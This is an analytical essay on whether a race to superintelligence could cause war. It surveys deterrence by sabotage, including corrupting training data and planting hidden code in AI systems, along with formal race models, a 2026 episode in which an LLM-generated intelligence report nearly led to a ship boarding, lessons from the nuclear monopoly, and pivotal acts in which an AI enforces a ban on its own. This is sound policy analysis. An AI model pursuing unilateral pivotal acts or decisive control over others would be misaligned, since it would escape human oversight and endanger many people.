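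War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to superintelligence and highlights two of his reasons. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reason to misrepresent them. A settlement may also depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep, which is called a commitment problem.

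Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years, and each would lose 50 in a war. They are equally strong this year, but from next year the rising country would be certain to win. If the declining country fights now, it has an even chance of getting everything, so it can expect 500 minus the 50 lost in the war, or 450. If it waits, it can get at most 100, even if the rising country gives up its whole share this year, because the rising country can take everything from then on. Sharing equally for ten years would give each country 500, which is better for both than fighting now. But after the first year the rising country would gain by breaking that agreement. The declining country knows this, so it may attack even if the rising country has no hostile plans.

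Powell (2006), another political scientist, found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by countries that gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. His example of the last is the dispute over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Czechoslovakia had fortifications and large arms factories, so giving way to Germany there made Germany harder to resist later. Control of Taiwan's chip factories could have a similar effect in a race to build AI.

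The losses from fighting matter as much as the shift in power. If each country lost 450 instead of 50 by fighting, the declining country could expect to end up with only 50 and would do better to take the 100. Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war, which is probably one reason American presidents never acted on the proposals they heard for preventive war. But a rival that expects AI to cancel its nuclear deterrent has a reason to threaten nuclear war while the threat still works.

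### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable a superintelligence project before it gets close to succeeding, and well before war becomes their only option. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten the others' survival, because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it, in which case the AI could destroy everyone. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

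A rival could begin quietly and escalate if that failed. The paper gives no death tolls, but the likely harm rises steeply at the end:

| Step | What the rival might do | Likely immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Hack phones and office chat programs to learn about the project | None |
| Covert sabotage | Blackmail an insider, or corrupt the training data so that the finished AI performs badly | Little or none |
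| Open cyberattack | Shut down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant | Few deaths, but more if hospitals lose power |
| Physical attack | Hit data centers with missiles | Deaths among staff and neighbors |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI | Anything up to nuclear war |

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile attacks would probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods are easy. A single unknown flaw in a phone or a chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so a company might not realize anyone had interfered.

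Covert sabotage has been compared to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Stuxnet delayed Iran's program without starting a war or, as far as anyone knows, killing anybody. But Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so its reaction is weak evidence of how the United States or China, which have them, would react.

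Protecting an AI project would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the construction.

They want governments to preserve this vulnerability deliberately, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Governments would promise not to fortify their data centers, explain how they might escalate, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Building the data centers far from cities would do the most to limit deaths if an attack still happened.

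### Detection, thresholds and dispersed computing

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that holds too, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three claims are true.

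The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a large war. So even under assumptions fairly favorable to sabotage, it would lead to about two dangerous confrontations for every three times it restrained the leader.

China might also fail to notice the danger in time. Delaney reports that influential people there seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Spies can find out what a project is doing, but predicting what its results will make possible is much harder. Delaney thinks that even rapid self-improvement by AI would probably take months or years, long enough for China to respond. A much slower advance would let China keep up and give it less reason to attack.

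It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but the United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with minor attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

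That reply works badly for covert sabotage. The United States can't take an attack as a warning if it mistakes the attack for a software fault. To send a message, China would have to reveal the sabotage, and would then lose the deniability that makes it relatively safe.

The United States could also move its AI work to fortified sites or spread it over many data centers. Delaney points out that AI computing is now concentrated in a few places, so dispersing it would take time and money and might let China catch up. China might also plant hidden code in American AI systems, or claim to have done so, and the American military might be afraid to rely on them.

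If all this failed, China could explode several nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics and the power grid. The explosions themselves might kill nobody, but a long national blackout could kill a great many people. Better protection for data centers might therefore stop the harmless kinds of sabotage and leave only the most destructive ones.

### A model of the race

A country that fears a rival's project can also try to finish its own first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this choice and compares it with a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear case, attacking costs I and has a probability π of destroying the other side's weapons, which wins a prize worth V. If the attack fails, retaliation does damage worth D. A country that waits gets zero, because deterrence preserves the peace. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is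 greater than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when the attack has a 90 percent chance of success, and 102 when the chance is 50 percent. Doubling the damage roughly doubles both figures, so the prospect of a worse war makes an attack less attractive.

In the AI race, π is the chance that a newly deployed AI does what its makers want. Tan assumes that success gives the winner everything, with no retaliation to fear, and that failure harms everyone equally. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same for the country that deploys and the country that waits, so it cancels out of the comparison. The prize then only has to exceed I/π, however bad the disaster would be. That threshold is about 1.1 times I at a 90 percent chance of success and 2 times I at 50 percent.

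Suppose the prize is 50 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A country that deploys its AI can expect to lose 26 (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 − 1). If it lets its rival deploy instead, it can expect to lose 50. So it deploys, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 102 in this example, and a larger D would widen it.

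A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its AI has a 60 percent chance of working as intended and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. If D is 100, that difference adds 10 to the value of going first. The added value grows with D, so such a country will want to move faster the more it fears a disaster.

The weak point is the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Let q be the probability that it does. Waiting then has an expected cost of only q(1 − π)D, and the prize must exceed:

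(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

Setting q to 1 gives Tan's AI race, while setting it to 0 gives his nuclear standoff. With the same values of I and D, the results in between are:

| Chance that the rival goes ahead | Prize needed if π = 0.9 | Prize needed if π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 102 |

The size of the disaster matters again as soon as the rival might hold back, and even a one-in-ten chance of that raises the prize needed at even odds from 2 to 12. Tan replies that he is modeling a race already underway, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race, in which cooperation can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. But governments in a race can still negotiate, and companies sometimes postpone a release, so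 a q of exactly 1 seems too pessimistic.

Waiting could also make AI safer. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but he compares deploying and waiting at a single moment, so π is the same for both. Suppose the rival needs another year before it can deploy, and research in that year raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. A country that waited could then expect to lose 25 even if its rival deployed, slightly less than the 26 it could expect to lose by deploying at once.

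Tan suggests that countries could share the prize. In the example with even odds, the loser would have to receive about 49.5 percent of it to eliminate the suicide region. This raises the commitment problem again, because the winner would have little reason to give up that much after winning.

### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to stop it. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If they are right, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might leave it alone if they didn't understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The United States could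 try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the United States could easily lose.

A rival would have options between giving in and starting an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think it might attack American data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would be gambling that the United States, which would also want to avoid nuclear war, would accept a limited war rather than risk its cities.

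Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that nobody races and will race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would want to race whatever the other did. Tan's numbers can also produce a trust dilemma. With a prize of 50 and a 50 percent chance of disaster, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 52 percent likely to go ahead. Inspections could help by lowering that estimate.

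Their argument is strongest against people who are confident that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would do so. It also assumes that governments mainly want security. A government that wanted to dominate others might value winning so highly that it would race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

### Would a nuclear power fight over AI?

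*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers a preventive war possible but gives several reasons to doubt that one would happen. Political leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

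Leaders may already be taking AI too seriously for the first of these doubts to last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and foreign governments can read that as a statement of American aims. The danger of attacking a nuclear power is a better reason for doubt. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. Leaders willing to hack a Chinese or American data center might still be unwilling to bomb it.

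AI could also contribute to a war that started over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish.

Governments could easily misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might each believe they were ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.

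AI contributed to a similar misjudgment in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A US intelligence report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report. Officials called off the operation after finding that the AI had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the original CNN story relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

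Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a long chain of further mistakes, and officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. Inspectors can look at a ship's cargo, but they would find it harder to tell whether a data center was training a dangerous AI or serving ordinary customers, since both uses can involve the same chips.

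### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Governments ordinarily make promises believable by giving something up or risking a loss. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage his reputation and the country's.

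A decisive lead in AI would weaken such promises. A penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that had become far richer and more powerful. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might have become too weak to do so. An aggressive government could also promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then attack. Even a sincere promise might not last, because a new president could have other aims, or the same one could change his mind once domination became possible.

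A leader could instead make domination difficult or impossible for itself, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". In Delaney's example, the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build another AI without that rule. Other countries would have to verify that the AI worked this way and that no unrestricted copy existed. Inspections thorough enough to prove this might also give away the technology.

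Foreign governments may not distinguish private American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. A government's promise might therefore do little to reassure rivals if its AI companies talked openly about winning a race for dominance.

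Patell and Guest doubt that their measures would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States could and would destroy it, but they are more optimistic about rivals that are unsure. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 40 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 10 percent. If a partly convincing US promise not to use the advantage against China halved the last figure, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent, which might be enough to stop China from risking a war. The promise would also only need to last until China caught up.

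Even a rival that trusted American intentions, though, would have a reason to sabotage the project if it feared the United States might lose control of its AI. Joint safety work or inspections might reduce that fear, but they would also make it harder to keep a lead.

A leader that wanted to control the world would have a more basic problem, because giving its rivals an effective guarantee would mean giving up the ability to dominate them. It could keep that ability only by making a promise it might later break, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect this from the start.

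## Could control be kept without continuing harm?

A country that won control of the world would have to keep others from taking it back. If the United States had won control in the 1940s, it would have had to search the world for uranium work, punish countries that hid it, and perhaps occupy the Soviet Union. Enforcing one narrow ban does much less harm than governing a hostile population, but someone still has to enforce it for as long as the danger lasts.

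### Inspecting and occupying the Soviet Union

Atomic weapons were easier to police than many others because nobody could make them in quantity without uranium and a huge industry. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, who were mostly mining uranium in East Germany. Inspectors who could travel freely would almost certainly have noticed a project that large. But Holloway puts it at only about 1,000 people in early 1945. A government could hide work on that scale in a few laboratories and expand it once the inspectors left.

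The United States would also have had to inspect a country that wanted to cheat. In the letter that opens the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946), Acheson's committee doubted that inspection alone would work even among countries that had signed an agreement. A defeated Soviet Union would have submitted only under threat, and each time its officials refused to let inspectors in, the Americans would have had to bomb, invade or accept the refusal.

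Iraq later showed how inspection can lead to war. UN inspectors dismantled its nuclear program after 1991, but the government obstructed them, and American and British aircraft bombed the country in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

An occupation would have made inspection easier, but it would have taken a large army. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the number of people they had to protect or control. McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, made similar comparisons for other cases. The Soviet Union had roughly 170 million people after the war, so their ratios imply the following:

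| Case | Security forces per 1,000 people | Same ratio in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, June 1947 | 5.6 | 950,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 1.1 million |
| Philippines, 1900 | 9.8 | 1.7 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 3.4 million |
| American zone of Germany, as planned in 1945 | 21 | 3.6 million |

These figures leave out the soldiers' time at home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is abroad on six-month tours, each unit gets a year between tours. Keeping 3.4 million troops in the Soviet Union on that rotation would have taken an army of about 10 million, nearly as many people as the American armed forces had before they demobilized. Longer tours would not have changed the proportion, though draftees could have served one tour and gone home.

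The German figures fell so far because there was no insurgency. But the Allies had destroyed the German army and forced an unconditional surrender, whereas General Harmon's committee expected most Soviet citizens to rally to their government. An occupation of the Soviet Union would probably have been more like the war in Malaya, where Britain fought Communist guerrillas for twelve years. About 71,000 of the 111,000 people in the forces fighting the guerrillas were local police and special constables. With a similar share of local recruits, the Americans and their allies would have needed about 1.2 million troops of their own.

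These estimates are rough. Quinlivan wrote that his cases illustrated his argument rather than proved it, and the foreword to McGrath's study says the common standard of 20 troops per 1,000 people rests on questionable assumptions. An article on the US Army's website objects that both men mixed peaceful occupations with counterinsurgencies and peacekeeping missions, though these need different forces. The places they studied were also much smaller than the Soviet Union. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) says Quinlivan's standard implied 500,000 troops even for Iraq in 2003, which had 25 million people. Quinlivan thought some countries were so populous that they were "simply not candidates for stabilization by external forces". One to three and a half million troops is a reasonable guess for the Soviet Union, but even the larger force might have failed.

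The death toll is harder to estimate than the number of troops. As many as 200,000 Filipino civilians, or about 3 percent of the population, died from violence, famine and disease during the American conquest of the Philippines. The same share of the Soviet population would be about 5 million people, nearly twice as many as Harmon's committee expected the atomic bombs to kill. Better medicine or less resistance could have kept the number far lower, though famine in a bombed country could have made it higher.

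### Could the monopoly have lasted for decades?

The best argument that control could have been kept without continuing harm is that uranium seemed scarce. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, through which Groves bought rights to uranium ore around the world. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of December 1945, he estimated that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He wrote that Russian ores were far inferior and that the Russians probably couldn't use them unless they completely disregarded cost.

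Stalin did disregard cost. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to spare no expense. That year Soviet geologists found large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany. Groves had also warned in his letter that controlling all the world's uranium was impossible, and that the Trust's group held only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that countries might develop in ten years or more. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Stalin knew some of the Trust's secrets from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for him.

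The United States might have slowed the Soviets more by using force. At the end of the war, American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over to the Soviets. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from Eastern Europe, and the deposits in Central Asia were so remote that they would take years to develop. Seizing the German mines might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by several years. It would have required far fewer troops than occupying the Soviet Union, but they would have had to fight the Soviet army in Germany.

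Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly by less than many people think. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and they copied its design for their first test in 1949. But Soviet physicists had already calculated in 1941 that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of nuclear explosive. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites Holloway's book for the estimate that, without espionage, the Soviets would have needed another year or two. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the monopoly to 1950 or 1951.

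One reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that the important secret was which wartime superweapon would work. In the reader's view, everybody knew this after Japan's surrender, and any country with a hundred good engineers could then build a bomb. The size of the Soviet project shows that it took far more than a hundred engineers, but the reader is right that nobody could take the knowledge back. The reader also pointed out that enriching uranium takes unusual equipment and leaves traces, so other countries can detect it in time to intervene. That makes it possible to limit the spread of the bomb, but a monopoly ends as soon as one other country succeeds in building one.

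Suppose ten other countries are able to build a bomb, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so before anyone stops it. The first country's monopoly then has only a 5 percent chance of lasting thirty years (0.99³⁰⁰). If better inspection cuts each country's yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the monopoly has a 74 percent chance of lasting that long. Some of the ten would be allies. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, so the United States would have had to threaten both to keep its monopoly.

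American voters might also have lost patience. President Roosevelt said in early 1945 that, for political reasons, the United States could keep troops in Germany for only two years. They stayed much longer, but by the end of the 1940s they were protecting West Germans from the Soviet Union, which was more popular than searching Russian factories would have been.

A nuclear monopoly lasting decades was therefore possible but unlikely, and would have required repeated wars or a very long occupation. Slowing the spread of the bomb was much more practical. Treaties, export controls and pressure have helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine.

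### Technologies that might require worldwide policing

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in Atomic Archive's text, says the policing problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if countries could have made atomic bombs from clay, iron or another common material. Bostrom's paper similarly starts by asking what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed those materials, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

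Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it is organized. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

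Bostrom's first remedy is preventive policing, in which states watch people closely enough to stop anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. In the extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behavior, and officers check what it flags. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

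Policing individuals does not restrain governments, which may rush to use a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom's proposed remedy is global governance strong enough to ban the weapon and inspect every country. He notes that a single superpower could in theory impose this on everyone else. This is the best reason to think that a decisive strategic advantage might prevent more harm than it causes.

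The remedies could themselves do a lot of harm. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also thinks that, once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, locking up all of the more than 8,000 would mean imprisoning over 800,000 innocent people.

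The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes the need for all this, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technology will keep advancing. The first point helps only if nobody wants to cause one, since one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon might be enough. The second would still require control, because somebody would have to enforce a halt to research.

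Bostrom also thinks it might be too late to build a surveillance system after the dangerous invention appears. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who wanted to switch it on.

### Could world government become permanent tyranny?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considers the danger of lasting totalitarianism serious enough to count against world government. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its leaders hand power to successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens their faith, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face that choice because there would be no freer countries outside it.

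Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). He thought people who turned to world government to prevent other catastrophes could easily cause this one.

Bostrom shares the fear of permanent tyranny, but he argues that a carefully designed surveillance system might reduce the risk of tyranny if it kept people from building a harsher system in a panic. Such a system might, for example, require officials to get permission from several independent bodies before looking at anyone's data.

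Both arguments depend on probabilities that nobody knows. If world government raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 5 to 10 percent, it would have to lower the chance of an equally bad disaster by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's safeguards are plausible for a government that many countries set up together, but a country that had just taken control by force would have less reason to give independent bodies a veto, and nobody outside could force it to.

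AI makes Caplan's worry more serious. Occupying the Soviet Union would have been so expensive that the Americans would have had a strong reason to leave. Cheap automated surveillance would remove that reason. Caplan also sees great danger in anything that helps a regime solve the succession problem, and an AI that kept enforcing the founders' rules after their deaths could do that.

### The pivotal act

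A winner could avoid most of these problems by preventing one danger and otherwise leaving the world alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of intervention a "pivotal act". He expects that unless the first people with a safe and powerful AI use it to stop everyone else, someone will build an AI that destroys humanity. His best-known example is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI systems. He offers it only to illustrate how drastic the act would have to be.

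Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, criticizes the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* as a plan to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force, even if nobody gets hurt. He argues that the plan harms any institution that adopts it. A company that intends to disable its competitors gives them and their governments a reason to distrust it, race against it or attack first.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests reaching the same result through many smaller steps by many people and institutions. He admits this takes more coordination but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks. One of his examples is an "AI immune system", in which defensive technology across society would stop dangerous AI.

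According to a paraphrase in the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky replied that this example would also need measures far outside what the public now accepts. On one reading, his challenge is that nobody can yet name an effective plan that avoids them. He may be right, but public opinion can change, and an unpopular law that many governments pass is less likely to start a war than a surprise attack by one company. Critch's approach is safer if there is time for it. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if a single reckless project could destroy the world before governments agree on anything.

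A limited aim would reduce the harm considerably. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has about 2,500 staff. Even the lowest estimate of the number of people needed to occupy the Soviet Union was nearly 400 times that. The agency can be so small because most governments accept its inspections and because it looks for only a few materials and activities.

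A single act would probably not be enough to keep control. If someone destroyed every GPU, the chip factories could make more. Destroying the factories too would only delay new chips by some years, because engineers would still know how to rebuild them. Those engineers' governments would be angry and would hide the next project better. Whoever carried out the act would then have to repeat it, inspect the world indefinitely, or use the delay to negotiate a ban that other countries would help enforce. Only the ban would let them give up control.

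An AI could enforce the ban by itself, blocking dangerous projects and doing nothing else. That would require no occupying army and might kill very few people. But its makers would have to decide whether anyone could change its instructions. If nobody could, a mistake in the definition of a dangerous project might last forever, but anyone with that power might order the AI to block political opponents as well.

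## Would it be right to take control if few people died?

The main argument for taking control of the world by force is that holding back could be worse. Russell and others who wanted to exploit the atomic monopoly expected a much larger war once both sides had the bomb, and thought a threat or a smaller war could prevent it. The argument is strong if its estimates are right, but nobody could check them. Most philosophers who write about war reject it, and some of their objections would apply even if nobody died.

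### A smaller war now or a larger one later

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reconstructs Russell's reasoning as utilitarian, judging policies by their consequences. In this reconstruction, if the Soviet Union built atomic bombs, a war in which both sides used them was likely sooner or later, and a one-sided war in the 1940s would do far less harm. If those were the only alternatives, the one-sided war was the lesser evil, even for someone who gave future deaths somewhat less weight.

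A threat makes the argument stronger because the other side may give in. Let p be the chance of a great war later if nobody takes control, and p′ the chance if somebody tries to. The later war would kill L people. The other side refuses the threat with probability q, and the war that follows a refusal kills N people. Forcing the issue saves lives on average if:

(p − p′) × L > q × N

Suppose the chance of refusal is 50 percent and the resulting war would kill 10 million people. The expected cost is then 5 million lives. If the later war would kill 200 million, the attempt only has to make it 2.5 percentage points less likely (5 million divided by 200 million). A fall from 20 percent to 17.5 percent would be enough. Other guesses give very different thresholds:

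| Chance of refusal | Deaths if the threat is refused | Deaths in the later war | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 million | 200 million | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 10 million | 200 million | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 10 million | 200 million | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 50 million | 200 million | 22.5 points |
| 90% | 50 million | 5 billion | 0.9 points |

The first row uses the Harmon committee's estimate of deaths from the bombing alone. The 50 million stands for a long war in which the Soviet army overran Western Europe and the Allies had to fight their way back. The 5 billion is roughly the number who might starve after the largest nuclear war that climate scientists have modeled.

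Lackey thinks Russell got the crucial facts wrong. In 1947 exercises, nearly half of Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to get off the ground. Lackey thinks a war in 1948 would have led to a massacre of innocent people in Russia and left the Soviet army holding all of continental Western Europe. He suspects that merely delivering the ultimatum could have led to the same occupation. The size of the American stockpile was secret, but Lackey argues that Russell should have allowed for his own ignorance. When someone at a 1948 meeting asked Russell why he expected a short war, he said "some people who knew" had told him so.

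The result also depends on how long control would last. Suppose the risk of a great war is 0.5 percent a year once both sides have the bomb, which adds up to 18 percent over forty years. A takeover that removed the risk for all forty years would easily pass the 2.5-point test, but one that delayed the Soviet bomb by only five years would fail, because it would lower the total by about 2 points.

Deaths after the war count too. If an occupation of the Soviet Union killed as large a share of the population as the American conquest of the Philippines did, each refusal would lead to about 5 million more deaths, and the threshold would rise from 2.5 to 3.75 points. The inequality leaves out lost liberty, and people who agreed on every other number could still disagree about how many lives that liberty was worth.

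A government that already wants a war can usually justify it by making optimistic guesses about that war and pessimistic guesses about the one it wants to prevent.

### What the years without a great war prove

By late 2026, Washington and Moscow had both been nuclear-armed for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous*, written when nuclear weapons had gone unused for almost seventy years, argues that the fear is out of proportion to the threat. It suggests that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have been the last real danger of a thermonuclear war.

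This history is good evidence against a very high risk but weak evidence about a moderate one:

| Chance of a great nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 32% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 4% | 4% | 96% |

People who thought a great war almost certain within a decade or two were probably wrong, but even a risk of 1 percent a year would have made one slightly more likely than not by 2026. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studied how deterrence might fail, estimated in 2008 that each year there was a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to full nuclear war. If refusal and war had the likelihood and death toll assumed in the 2.5-point example, a takeover that removed the whole risk for 77 years would have killed more people than it saved at the low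 end of Hellman's range. At the high end, it would have saved about thirteen times as many as it killed.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification, since much of the danger may have come in a few bad weeks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If he was right, the peaceful outcome was partly luck and doesn't show that the gamble was safe.

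The long peace shows that Russell left out a possibility when he reduced the choice to an early war, a worse war later or submission. Lackey calls a similar choice in Russell's 1945 article a false dilemma, and Perkins names peaceful coexistence as the missing alternative. But nobody in 1948 could have known how likely coexistence was.

### Just war theory

Just war theory requires more than that a war save lives on balance. A government needs a just cause, which usually means defending itself or others against aggression. War must be a last resort. The expected good must be large enough to justify the harm (proportionality). Once the fighting starts, soldiers must aim at military targets and spare civilians (discrimination). The lesser-evil inequality roughly tests proportionality, so a war could satisfy it and still be unjust.

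The requirement of just cause is the hardest for a preventive war to meet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this standard in 1967, when it attacked Egypt as Egyptian troops massed near its border. He rejected attacking a state merely because it is growing stronger.

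By that standard, the United States had no just cause during its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union was hostile and was building a bomb, but American studies of the time predicted that it would avoid a major war for several years (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

Walzer also objected on practical grounds that power is always shifting between countries, so a rule that allowed war to stop a rival's rise would lead to one war after another. The Soviets could have used the same rule in 1946, when they faced a hostile country with a growing stock of atomic bombs. They had at least as much reason to fear the future as the Americans did.

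The philosopher Jeff McMahan has raised a problem with killing conscripts in a preventive war. Killing an attacking soldier is usually easy to justify because of what he is doing, but these conscripts may have done nothing yet, and many might never have taken part in an attack.

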